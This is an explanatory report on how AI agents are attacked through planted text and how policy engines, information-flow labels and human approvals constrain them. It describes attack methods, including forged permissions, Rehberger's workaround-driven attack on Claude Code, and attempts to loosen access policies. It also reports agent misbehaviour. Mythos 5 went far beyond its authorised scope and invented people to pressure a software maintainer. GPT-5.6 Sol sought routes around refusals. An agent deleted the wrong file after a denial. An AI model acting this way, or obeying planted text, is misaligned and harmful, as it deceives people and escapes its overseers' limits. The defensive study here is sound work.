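Some planted text contains a command, like the paragraph in Emily's email. Other planted text contains no command but leads the agent to think it may do more than it is allowed to. For example, an outsider might put a forged note in a shared folder saying that the finance department has approved sending full customer records to the auditors. The agent does nothing with the note until an employee asks it to send the auditors a summary, and then it attaches the records as well. AuthorizationBench included both kinds of malicious text.

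False permissions are probably harder to filter out than direct orders. An email that orders an assistant to forward invoices is odd, but a forged policy or approval looks just like the many real ones in a company. The agent also carries out the harmful action as part of a job its user requested, so the action fits the conversation.

Ordinary memory software can produce the same error without an attacker. Many agents periodically condense their stored notes. Shah and Kathrotia describe tests in which this process kept a claim but dropped the limits that came with its source, so the agent later treated the claim as more authoritative than it was. This happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each stored note with its source's authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

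In the worst case, planted text changes the permissions themselves. Lee and Lee study companies that share trade documents through software that enforces written agreements. An agent reads a company's old database and drafts the policy that will govern access to it, and a person approves the draft. An outsider who controls a column name or a sample value in that database could use it to influence the draft and loosen the rules for their own agents.

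A loosened access rule can be hard to spot. Lee and Lee tested 90 small edits, six of which only moved a data field into a different sensitivity category. All six changed who could access what, but a program that compared the old and new policy text flagged none of them, because the text had not changed. Lee and Lee conclude that an agent should never be able to publish the rules that bind it, and that changing a field's category should need the same approval as changing the policy.

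### Attacks on products in use

EchoLeak was a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office work. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, writes that it showed how planted text could extract data without the user doing anything. Because the victim did not have to click a link or approve a step, advising employees about suspicious messages would not have helped.

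In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger attacked Claude Code while it was running in auto mode with a second model checking its actions. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, reports that Anthropic had commissioned an outside firm to test auto mode against prompt injection. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attacks succeeded. Rehberger's attack succeeded about 60 to 80% of the time, though in a small sample.

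Rehberger built a website that obstructed the agent's normal way of reading a page, then asked the agent to summarise that page. He planted no harmful command. The agent's own workarounds led it step by step to run the attacker's code. It sensibly refused to run an unknown program, but the safer-looking alternative it chose led to that code. "An attack does not tell the model what to do," Rehberger wrote. Every step was a plausible way to read the page, so a checker that compares the agent's actions with the user's request probably had little reason to flag anything. This was a researcher's demonstration, and nobody lost any data.

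Thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, on 29 October 2026, and Binance published an incident report on 3 November. According to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), the attack began in June, when an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance noticed, gave him a new machine and changed his credentials, but by then the attackers knew what his job was and who his colleagues were. In September they offered another engineer a job at a fake company and gave him a coding test that contained malware.

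On 20 October, the attackers used the second engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of systems belonging to two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers from Binance's wallets. They took 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in the first four minutes, then moved on to bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies. By 3 November, exchanges and investigators had frozen or intercepted around $2.85 billion of the stolen assets, and Binance had promised to cover its customers' losses. Binance has also rebuilt systems and withdrawn the affected engineers' credentials, as Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist*.

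Published accounts of the theft do not explain what the AI tool was or exactly what it did for the attackers, and they do not mention planted text. The attackers controlled an employee's computer, so the tool may have treated their instructions as the employee's. If so, this was impersonation, and a model that recognised every prompt injection would still have followed them. The tool would still have been a confused deputy if it could reach systems that the employee's own account could not.

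Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blames AI more than the facts support. The first engineer was trying to install an AI coding tool in June, but the infection came from a tampered copy of Homebrew, an ordinary program for installing software, which he reached through a malicious advertisement. The internal AI tool became involved four months later.

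Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, considers that tool the only new element. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he calls the rest classical methods, including a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission. "None of it required a model," he said. He advises running unfamiliar code only in a disposable virtual machine, which works even if the employee suspects nothing.

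### How often injections succeed

The success rate of prompt injection depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets (the attack budget). VentureBeat reported results for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026 and since replaced by newer ones. When the model was operating a computer through its graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

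If each of those attempts had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would have reached 86% after ten attempts, and success would have been almost certain after 200. The actual rise was much slower, which means that attacks almost always failed in some situations and succeeded quickly in others. A company therefore learns more from repeatedly attacking its own agent, in the company's own setting, than from a published average.

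The most current comparison, *FrontierBreach* by the security company PromptArmor, covers 22 models, some released as late as November 2026. PromptArmor took professional tasks from an existing benchmark and planted attacks in them that were based on ones it had found in real use. The attackers' aims included stealing data and installing ransomware. The attacks succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in 2.4% of cases, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 7.6% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 10.0%. The worst result was 91.4%, for xAI's Grok 4.5. The margins of error for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are about four percentage points each, so their order could easily be reversed.

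PromptArmor ran the models at medium reasoning effort and gives the budget as *k* = 5, presumably five runs of each case. If a single success in five runs counts as a breach, and the runs are independent, Claude Fable 5.2's 10.0% implies only about a 2% chance per attempt. If the figure is an average over the five runs, the chance per attempt is 10%. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks and advertises the benchmark's high success rates, so it selected these attacks because they work, as a competent attacker would.

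Developers report lower rates of successful attack in their own tests. According to Cross, OpenAI announced in October that its GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections, the kind hidden in material the agent reads, and 99.99% of direct ones. If attempts were independent, an attacker would still have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 indirect injections. Such scores can also overstate a model's resistance. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) acknowledges that the company's latest models already scored too well on the usual tests for those tests to be informative. OpenAI therefore trained a model, GPT-Red, to invent new attacks.

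Digital Applied (2026) quotes a success rate from the June system card of 0.41% for injection attacks on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. The attackers could adapt their text and had 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, as the same model as Mythos 5.1 with more safeguards. These safeguards can pass a request to a fallback model. The blogger paddo (2026) writes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on that fallback. Someone choosing an agent for its resistance to injection needs to know the attack success rate for every model that might handle the work.

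### Authority passed from one agent to another

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents with different permissions. Suppose an online shop has a support agent that reads customers' messages and a finance agent that issues refunds. The support agent cannot pay anyone, but it can send requests to the finance agent. A customer plants instructions in a complaint, and the support agent passes on a request for a large refund. The finance agent sees a request from inside the company, checks its own permission to issue refunds, and pays.

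Each agent stayed within its own permissions, yet a customer who could reach only the support agent used the finance agent's greater authority. The finance agent was also less likely than the support agent to notice the attack, because the customer's text reached it as a request from a fellow agent.

The usual remedy is to pass authority along with the request and never let it grow. When agent *A* delegates a task to agent *B*, *B* may use only permissions that *A* also has. Shah and Kathrotia point out that the harness can check this by comparing the two sets of permissions, without using a model. In the shop's case, the rule blocks the refund because the support agent had no authority to make payments, so it had none to pass on.

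But it also blocks every legitimate refund. The shop wants the support agent to be able to start a refund that it cannot issue alone, just as Tymshare wanted customers to trigger an update to a statistics file that they could not write to themselves. A narrow enough capability can solve this. The shop could give the support agent one for each complaint, valid only for refunding that order to the original card, up to the price paid. A deceived support agent could still refund an order that it shouldn't, but it could not send the money to a stranger.

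Longer chains of delegation are harder to secure. Lee and Lee describe agents working three delegations away from the organisation that signed the agreement. An agent in such a chain could lie about whom it is acting for, so their design has each delegation carry a digital signature that can be traced back to the original organisation. They have not yet tested this part. They also note that their design does not stop an agent from passing data it lawfully holds to another agent that should not have it. Checking permissions would not catch this, because the first agent passes on no permissions.

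### Does better reasoning protect an agent?

A model that reasons well should be better at recognising that it shouldn't follow instructions it finds in an invoice. Newer models do generally resist such injections better, but PromptArmor's figures for successive models from five developers show that the improvement is uneven.

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: 33.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 7.6% |
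| xAI | Grok 4.5: 91.4% | Grok 4.7: 33.3% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max: 36.2% | Qwen3.8-Max: 30.5% |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2: 39.0% | GLM-5.3: 37.1% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3: 31.4% | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 50.0% |

The changes for Alibaba and Z.ai are within the margin of error, and Moonshot's later model did clearly worse than its earlier one. If more capable models automatically resisted injection better, the results would probably be more consistent. Developers also train their models specifically to resist injection, and OpenAI built GPT-Red partly for this purpose. The large improvements may therefore owe more to that training than to better reasoning, but the table does not measure the two effects separately.

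A model may resist most attacks without reasoning about them. The security company Reco found that Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 had nearly identical safety scores, but Opus 4.8 usually identified the planted instruction and explained why it was declining, while Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time. An empty response is safe, but it lets an outsider stop the agent's work by planting something suspicious.

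An agent that resists manipulation by outsiders can still exceed its mandate. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark by the company Gray Swan. The following month, the same model went far outside its authorised scope in AISI's exercise.

Capability can also make a successful attack worse. Rehberger's attack relied on the agent's resourcefulness, since an agent that gave up at the first obstacle would never have reached the attacker's code. Once deceived, a more capable agent can find more valuable data and work around more failures for the attacker. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the success rate fell by a factor of 4.4, so the average damage per successful attack would have to rise by the same factor to cancel the gain. Nobody has measured whether damage rises that much. It almost certainly doesn't for an agent that can only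 read one inbox, but it might for one with an administrator's account.

Reasoning is least useful against a well-forged permission. A model can judge whether an approval is plausible, but if the forgery matches a real approval word for word, the model cannot tell them apart from the text alone. It needs evidence of who wrote the approval, and that evidence must come through a channel the attacker cannot write to. In one study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, a program checked where information came from by reading the source stated in the tool's output. A single planted line defeated the check in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The researchers fixed this by having the harness match each result to the tool call that produced it.

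## Checking each action before it runs

Companies often write security rules for their agents, but many exist only as text for the model to read. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of the instruction files that agents load when they start work. It found that 84–96% of the security rules in those files had no matching control in the harness. If the model misreads such a rule, or a stranger's text leads it to conclude that the rule doesn't apply, nothing else enforces it.

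A company can instead put the rule in ordinary software between the model and its tools. This software, called a policy engine, compares each action the model proposes with written rules, and only actions that pass reach the database, the mailbox or the bank.

### How the check works

The harness first puts the tool call into a standard form, because a model can write the same action in many ways. Fatmi gives three versions of a request to send the same email, one with its fields in a different order and another with a stray space and an empty field. Fatmi's system, Faramesh, reduces all three to the same text and computes a short fingerprint from it.

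The policy engine then looks up any facts the rules depend on and returns one of three decisions: allow the call, deny it, or refer it to a person. The facts have to come from a source the model cannot write to. If the model supplied both a table's name and its owner's name, a mistaken model could approve its own deletions.

An approval must also apply only to the call it was given for. Faramesh signs each approval together with the call's fingerprint, so an agent cannot get approval for one email and use it to send another. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) uses an approval that works only once, and only for the exact bytes the system is about to run.

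A check should refuse an action when an error occurs. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) describes a bug in an early version of ScopeGate, a policy engine for agents. ScopeGate was meant to deny payments above a ceiling, but it allowed one whose amount was NaN ("not a number"), a special value that is never greater than any number. The corrected version allows a payment only if the amount is a finite number between zero and the ceiling.

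These checks add little delay. Faramesh took a median of 2.24 milliseconds per decision on one computer, while a model often takes seconds to reply.

### A policy for Dana's agent

A short policy could have protected the finance team's table. In the version below, the engine reads `owner` and `days_since_change` from the database's records, not from the model's tool call.

```
DEFAULT: deny

list_tables(server):
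    allow  if server is "test"

drop_table(server, table):
    deny   if server is not "test"
    allow  if owner(table) is "nightly_tests"
           and days_since_change(table) >= 90
    refer  to owner(table) otherwise

ON ANY ERROR: deny
```

The engine reads the rules for a tool from top to bottom and stops at the first one that applies. Suppose the agent makes three calls:

- `drop_table("test", "run_0311_orders")`. The server is right, the nightly tests own the table, and nobody has changed it for 140 days. The engine allows the call.
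- `drop_table("live", "customers")`. The agent may use `drop_table`, and the call is correctly written, but it names the wrong server. The engine denies it because of that argument.
- `drop_table("test", "refund_samples")`. The server is right, but the finance team owns the table. The engine refers the call to the finance team, and the table stays where it is until someone answers.

The engine would still allow an agent to delete a test table that the finance team had since adopted, unless someone had updated the table's owner in the database.

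### What each design can stop

Dana's policy checks a tool's name and its arguments. Other designs check different things, and a company can combine them.

| Design | What it can stop | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Tool allowlist | Any use of a tool that the agent doesn't need | Harmful use of a tool that it does need |
| Checks on argument values | A payment to an unknown account | A harmful payment to a known one |
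| Short-lived credential for one task | Use of an old or unrelated token | Misuse while the credential is valid |
| Policy derived from the user's request | Actions unrelated to the request | Actions that the request leaves vague |
| Information-flow control | Leaks, and actions steered by a stranger's text | Overreach based on trusted information |

### Allowlists and argument checks

With a tool allowlist, the harness shows the model only the tools it may use and rejects calls to any other. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026), the source of the rates of unauthorised calls that Lee and Lee quote, tested three small models on 200 tasks that encouraged the use of a forbidden tool. In one task, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override the access controls and process a $5,000 refund. The table gives the share of tasks in which each model chose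 a forbidden tool.

| Model | No instructions about access | Permitted tools listed in the prompt | Forbidden tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The second column gives the correct rates for control by prompts alone. Lee and Lee attribute the first column's rates to this kind of control, but the models in those tests had no instructions about access.

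Even those rates may be higher than they would be in ordinary use, because Uppala forced the models to choose a tool every time. In a separate test without that requirement, Claude Haiku 4.5 received 100 requests that its permitted tools could not satisfy, and it called no tool 99% of the time. The other two models were much more likely to call one.

The zeros follow from the design, since the harness never offers the forbidden tools. They don't measure how an agent uses the tools it still has. When Lee and Lee tested whether protected data leaked, hiding tools barely helped, with leaks in 54 of 219 adversarial trials compared with 56 under instructions alone. In another test, protected fields reached the model in all 105 cases under instructions and in none under a rule that acted on the tool calls and their results. But the rule covered only the fields it named, and sensitive values elsewhere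 got through in all seven cases that tested this.

Checks on the values in a tool call are less common than limits on which tools an agent can use. Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of three products for building agents. These were LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which handles payments. All three can limit which tools an agent has, but none of them blocks calls with unauthorised values by default. Developers can add such a check, and Stripe's servers may do more than its public code shows.

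These products may check that a value has the right type, but an attacker's account number can pass that check because it is also valid text. In a demonstration with simulated payments, LangChain carried out a call that redirected a shop's income to `acct_ATTACKER_999`. ScopeGate denied the same call because the account was not on the shop's list.

ScopeGate also stopped all 29 unauthorised attempts by an attacking model that could read the reason for each refusal. It allowed all ten legitimate calls in the main test of normal use, but ten is a very small sample. A system that wrongly refused 26% of legitimate calls would still allow all ten about one time in twenty.

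Wrong argument values also matter when nobody is attacking. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examines tool calls with a valid but wrong argument. Such an error spoiled two thirds of the tasks the agents would otherwise have solved, and they rarely repeated the call with the right value.

### Credentials for a single task

If an agent finds a credential in a file, as the PocketOS agent did, it cannot use that credential if it expired when the earlier task ended. In some designs that Zhou and Zhang describe, the agent never holds the credential. A separate program keeps it, checks the user's approval and performs the one operation the approval covers.

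A permission's limits can get lost when one system translates them for another. Suppose a user lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The policy engine records this limit correctly, but the mail service accepts only a general permission to send mail. The service will then let the agent send anything to anyone, even though it checks the credential properly. The harness has to enforce the missing limits before the request reaches the service.

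A valid credential also doesn't show how much of the authority is left. Suppose an agent that may buy one item delegates the job to two others and lets each buy one. They can then buy two items without either breaking its limit. A single agent can also buy twice if a purchase times out and it tries again. Zhou and Zhang suggest a shared record in which an agent reserves the purchase before making it. If the outcome is unknown, the reservation has to stay in place until the shop confirms whether the sale went through.

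### Policies derived from the request

A permanent policy has to cover every task an agent might receive, which makes it too broad for most of them. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) creates a new policy for each request. In its example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first the policy allows only a search for that email. The list turns out to include posting a summary of recent mail to Slack, so a second model proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting.

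A program called a solver then uses logic to check whether the proposal would permit any call that the old policy did not. Progent applies a narrower policy automatically but needs approval for a wider one. If one of the emails contains a planted order to forward the inbox, it may deceive both models, but they still can't send mail without approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attacks in simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks. With GPT-4o, an old model, the attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. This was the result even though every request for a wider policy was approved. When a person reviewed the policies, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates widened the policy, so reviewing those updates would take little time.

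In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) ran Progent with a smaller model on the banking tasks. It did less well, reducing successful attacks from 46.5% to 5.6%. Twelve of the sixteen attacks that still succeeded involved two requests to pay a bill, neither of which gave the recipient's account number. A policy derived from a request cannot limit what the request leaves out, and Dana's request gave almost no details.

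NOMOS takes its rules from the company's written policy instead. A model extracts the rules once, a program checks them for faults, and a gate then applies them without using a model. For the banking tasks, one rule allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or paid before. The gate stopped every attempted payment to the attacker's account.

### Tracking where data came from

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and carries them over to anything the agent produces from that data. One label records whether the data came from a trusted source, and another records who may read it. A summary of a confidential invoice is therefore confidential too. The basic rule for secrecy, given in *Flowsh* (2026), is that data may leave only if every recipient has permission to read it.

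This protects Emily even if her agent treats the whole planted paragraph as true. Her invoices carry a label that lets only her and the accounts department read them, so the harness blocks any call that would send them to an outside address. It also blocks a reply to a genuine customer if the reply contains a line the agent copied from an invoice. An allowlist or a check on the recipient would let that reply through.

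The trust label limits what outsiders can make an agent do. CaMeL, a system that Zhou and Zhang survey, separates planning from data processing. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that this keeps untrusted data out of the planning model's input. An email can then supply an invoice amount but cannot add a step to the plan.

Someone has to label the data first. AgentDojo came without labels, so *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) worked them out from the task descriptions before testing its system. Labels also tend to spread. Shah and Kathrotia warn that if the harness condenses a long session into one summary, a single untrusted web page can make the whole summary untrusted. They suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately.

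Information-flow control would not have helped the finance team. Dana's request and the list of tables were both trusted, and deleting a table sends no data anywhere.

### What strict rules cost

A control can stop an agent doing harm by blocking most of what it does, so the control's success against attacks means little without a measure of its effect on ordinary work. Yu and colleagues measured both on AgentDojo, using the open model gemma-4-26B.

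| Setting | Successful attacks: before → after | Ordinary tasks completed: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Workspace | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |

The gate made the Slack agent almost useless. Its rules block changes to anything the user has not named, but many legitimate tasks require an agent to find a name or address in something it reads and then act on it. The gate cannot distinguish these tasks from attacks. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the account number appears only in the bill. A forged bill would look the same, so the gate blocks the payment.

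Whether the gate is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are and how much damage they do. Suppose one workspace task in a hundred contains an attack. Over 10,000 tasks, the gate would prevent about 7 successful attacks and cause about 2,200 ordinary tasks to fail. To justify the gate, a successful attack would have to do about 300 times as much damage as a failed task. That might be true if the agent handles payroll, but probably not if it arranges meetings.

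Milder measures interfere less with ordinary work but stop fewer attacks. On the banking tasks, repeating the user's request after each tool result did no measurable harm to ordinary work, but 31.9% of attacks still succeeded. Letting a model choose the tools for each task in advance reduced that to 11.8%, but also lowered task completion by 20.8 percentage points. Yu and colleagues also report that CaMeL lowers task completion by between 3 and 32 points, depending on the model. In Jing's benchmark of 313 cases, a policy gate cut successful attacks from 98.3% to 7.7% and wrongly denied 11.1% of legitimate actions.

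Strict rules can improve an agent's work when they describe the job well. In a simulation of airline customer service, an agent broke the airline's written policy in 66.3% of the changes it made to bookings and other records. The NOMOS gate reduced this to 2.6%, and the share of tasks completed rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, although on single attempts that rise could be due to chance. The agent made only a third as many changes, since most of its earlier ones had been violations. The 66.3% figure is debatable, because it falls to 36.8% if one confirmation from the customer can cover several changes.

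### What a policy engine misses

A policy engine checks a call against rules but has no access to the purpose behind it. The NOMOS gate allowed payments to people the user had paid before, so planted text could still make the agent pay them without breaking the rule. This happened in 8 of 288 attacked runs. With a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, it happened in 11 of 140, and in one of these the agent sent four payments of $10,000 when the user had only asked a question.

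A wrongful refusal can also cause an unauthorised action. In one simulated run, a user asked the agent to delete file 11, and the gate refused. The agent then deleted file 1. The gate allowed this because the number 1 appeared in the user's request, though only as a list number.

Permitted steps can add up to a forbidden result. If a policy allows transfers of up to $100, an agent can move $1,000 in ten transfers. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) acknowledges this weakness in its policy engine, which judges each call separately. Lee and Lee say that their design doesn't address it either, and that it is probably the most important of the threats they list, because planning agents are designed to break a goal into permitted steps.

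An engine that records earlier calls can enforce a limit on their total. *Bounded Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that keeps a session's history and budget and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. But an agent might read a salary list, summarise it and post the summary to a public channel. Each step is ordinary on its own, so a rule will catch the sequence only if its author anticipated it or the data was labelled.

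Rules that a model writes contain the model's mistakes. The model in NOMOS turned the instruction to authenticate the user before any action into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two lookup tools that perform the login. When Yu and colleagues left out the program that checks the rules, eight of the 14 airline rules and three of the five retail rules could never work as intended. A more capable model made some of the same kinds of error.

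That checking program finds rules that cannot work, but not rules that permit too much. In a travel task, the written policy allowed a calendar entry only if the user had asked for that event. The model turned this into a rule that required only that the user had asked for some change. The user's request to send an email met this rule, so the agent was able to add a hotel booking from a planted instruction to the calendar.

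An engine also checks only the calls that pass through it. If it allows an agent to run a script, the script can delete files or contact servers without another tool call. A sandbox is needed to contain those effects.

### Authorisation or alignment

Agents can often take actions they shouldn't, which Uchibeke calls "an authorization problem, not an alignment problem". Alignment here means training a model to behave as its developers and users want. Uchibeke argues that such training only makes bad actions less likely, while a policy engine gives the same answer every time, however persuasive the attacker is. A company can also change a policy in minutes without retraining the model.

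The evidence for this is a public contest run by APort, the company Uchibeke founded to develop the policy engine. Players tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. They succeeded in 74.6% of attempts under a permissive policy and in none of 879 attempts under a strict one, with $5,000 on offer. But Uchibeke describes the strict policy as having zero capabilities and a $0 limit, which would block legitimate transfers too. The result shows that the engine enforces its rules, but not that it could stop attackers while customers continued to use the bank.

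The results at the permissive level give some evidence that alignment helps. The model never tried to make a transfer in 202 of the 788 attempts, while the policy engine denied only five.

Yu and colleagues provide better evidence for authorisation, because their agents still had tasks to complete. Without the gate, gemma-4-26B broke the airline's policy in 66.3% of its changes and Llama 3.3 70B in 86.9%. The same ten rules cut these rates to 2.6% and 7.1%. The 7.1% figure is imprecise because it represents only two violations in 28 changes, but a company with such a gate evidently depends much less on its choice of model.

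One argument for alignment is that nobody can write a rule for every bad action. When Mythos 5 invented several people to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, each step was an ordinary message or post. Few companies would have had a rule against these steps, and a model that refused to deceive strangers would not have needed one. Some harm also involves no tool call. Four of the five attacks that got past the gate in the travel tasks succeeded because the agent recommended a hotel that an attacker had chosen.

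A model's alignment also affects what it does within the rules. Under identical banking rules, neither Llama 3.3 70B nor gemma-4-26B paid the attacker's account, but Llama made planted payments to known recipients nearly three times as often. When the engine refuses an action, a well-behaved model is also less likely to look for a route that the engine doesn't cover, something GPT-5.6 Sol often did in OpenAI's tests.

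The two forms of protection work best together. Without Progent, attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 in 6.8% of cases, a far lower rate than against GPT-4o, and Progent reduced this to 0.5%. But Progent stopped a smaller share of the attacks that worked on Claude Sonnet 4 (about 93%) than of those that worked on GPT-4o (about 97%). The numbers are small, but an attack subtle enough to fool a careful model may also be harder for a policy to block. If so, multiplying the two failure rates as if they were independent would underestimate the combined risk.

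The slogan overstates Uchibeke's position, which lists alignment as one of four necessary layers, along with authorisation, sandboxes and later evaluation. The practical disagreement is over which layer should handle which decisions. Software should enforce any limit that a company can express in facts the software can look up, such as an account, an amount or an owner, because the result doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Where the limit depends on what somebody meant, software applying a rule can at most flag the case as doubtful and refer it to a person.

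## Human approval and the agent's option to stop and ask

When the policy for Dana's agent refers the deletion of `refund_samples` to the finance team, someone on that team has to judge the request, and the agent's harness has to carry out the decision. Either step can fail, because people who see many requests approve nearly all of them, and some harnesses lose approvals or act on outdated ones.

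### What an approval gate must do

*Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) requires an approval gate both to stop rejected work and to ensure that approved work gets done, because a gate that stopped everything would meet the first requirement. The paper scores two trivial strategies on 100 pairs of approvals and rejections. Never acting prevented all 100 rejected actions but completed none of the approved ones, and always acting had the opposite result.

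The agent must finish an approved action within a set number of turns, provided that the action is still possible and any conditions attached to the approval still hold. At any moment, its outstanding work is

pending = actions approved in the latest decision − actions already completed

The word "latest" matters when people change their minds. If the finance team approves deleting two tables and then withdraws approval for one, a harness that follows the first decision will delete both.

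Approved work should also happen only once, and only in the form the person approved. Single-use approvals tied to one exact call partly achieve this. In *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026), the approval record also includes the evidence the reviewer saw and the policy in force. A small program holds the credential and checks this record before it acts. If anyone edits the item after approval, the approval lapses and the action may go back to a person. If the outside service fails to respond, the program retries with a key derived from the approval record, so that the service can recognise a repeated request.

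Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design by replaying records of past work, which shows that it is feasible but not how well it would handle live approvals. The design also depends on keeping the credential away from the agent, which is difficult when a coding agent can access the user's logins.

### How software loses a decision

Deng and colleagues looked for lost decisions in models, in harnesses and in finished workflows. They tested the models on customer service for a simulated shop. Each model handled 100 cases twice from the same starting point, once with an approval and once with a rejection. They checked the shop's records instead of relying on the agent's account.

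None of the three models carried out a rejected action in any of the 300 attempts. Of the 300 approved actions, GPT-6.1 Sol left four unfinished and Claude Haiku 5.5 left three. In one case, GPT-6.1 Sol had approval to cancel two orders, but cancelled one and asked again about the other. It is debatable whether all seven were failures. In another case, the model found a price difference in an exchange and asked the customer to confirm it, which may be the right response to new information.

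The researchers chose cases that seemed likely to cause trouble, so 7 in 300 is not the failure rate to expect in ordinary use. A model that made no errors in 100 rejections could still have a true failure rate as high as 3.7%. In a larger set of 3,300 approvals, the models left the approved action unfinished 68 times. Restating the exact action in the approval seemed to help GPT-6.1 Sol, but the improvement came from only three tasks and could be due to chance.

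The harnesses had more serious faults. When a customer wanted to cancel two orders, the agent asked for confirmation of each. If both approvals came back in one reply, Google's Agent Development Kit cancelled only one order. This happened in all three tasks tested, with all three models, but never when the approvals arrived separately.

CrewAI, another framework for building agents, can fail to run an action after a person approves it. This happens when one branch of a job waits for approval while another branch finishes. CrewAI stores the approval but never puts the waiting step back on its list of work. In tests, it skipped 336 of 672 approved actions this way and ran none of the 672 rejected actions. When the researchers repaired the scheduling in a copy of the code, all 672 approved actions ran. The tests repeat only 37 different actions under various settings, so they are evidence of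 a bug but not of how often CrewAI skips approved actions in general.

A third framework, Agno, acted on approvals that no longer applied. For example, a customer with $1,000 might approve a $600 transfer on condition that $300 stays in the account. If an authorised $200 payment goes out while the transfer is waiting, the transfer would leave only $200, so it needs a fresh decision. Agno made such transfers in all four relevant runs with each model. When a user withdrew one transfer and approved another, Agno also made the withdrawn transfer before it processed the new message. Although the new message had changed the conversation, the approval that Agno had stored stayed the same. Three other frameworks, LangGraph, Mastra and OpenAI's Agents SDK, passed the smaller tests the researchers gave them.

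The last group of tests used n8n, a program in which people build automated workflows by connecting steps on a screen. Of 59 public workflows that allowed a fair comparison, four performed the protected action after the user had chosen Reject. Three of these never checked the user's choice, so they sent a reply to a customer, queued a video or published a post whichever option the user chose. The fourth followed its rejection branch, but that branch recorded the status as "Approved".

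The researchers picked workflows whose approval steps they could interpret, and the sample was so small that the failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 16%. All four faulty workflows would have passed an inspection that only checked for an approval step. A company can test its own workflow for this fault by choosing Reject in a test copy and confirming that nothing happens.

### Why people approve almost everything

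A harness that carries out every decision correctly still depends on the person deciding. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see in Claude Code. Most of these prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To test how people respond to a harmful command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

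Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, but the rate was about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop may arise because the testers who reach 50 prompts are the ones who click fastest. The testers also had no files of their own at risk, and Anthropic published the result to support its decision to replace most prompts. People protecting their own work may refuse more often, but they would have to refuse several times as often to make the prompt a dependable control.

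Developers' own accounts also suggest that many approve requests without reading them carefully. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 practitioners about permission requests. Just under half said they read the requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One developer complained in an interview that reviewing defeats the purpose of a fast tool because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

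Developers who review an agent's code carefully often still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did so. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't (70% against 43%). This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much the developers used agents. The sample wasn't representative, but warning developers about the risks is evidently not enough to make them review actions closely.

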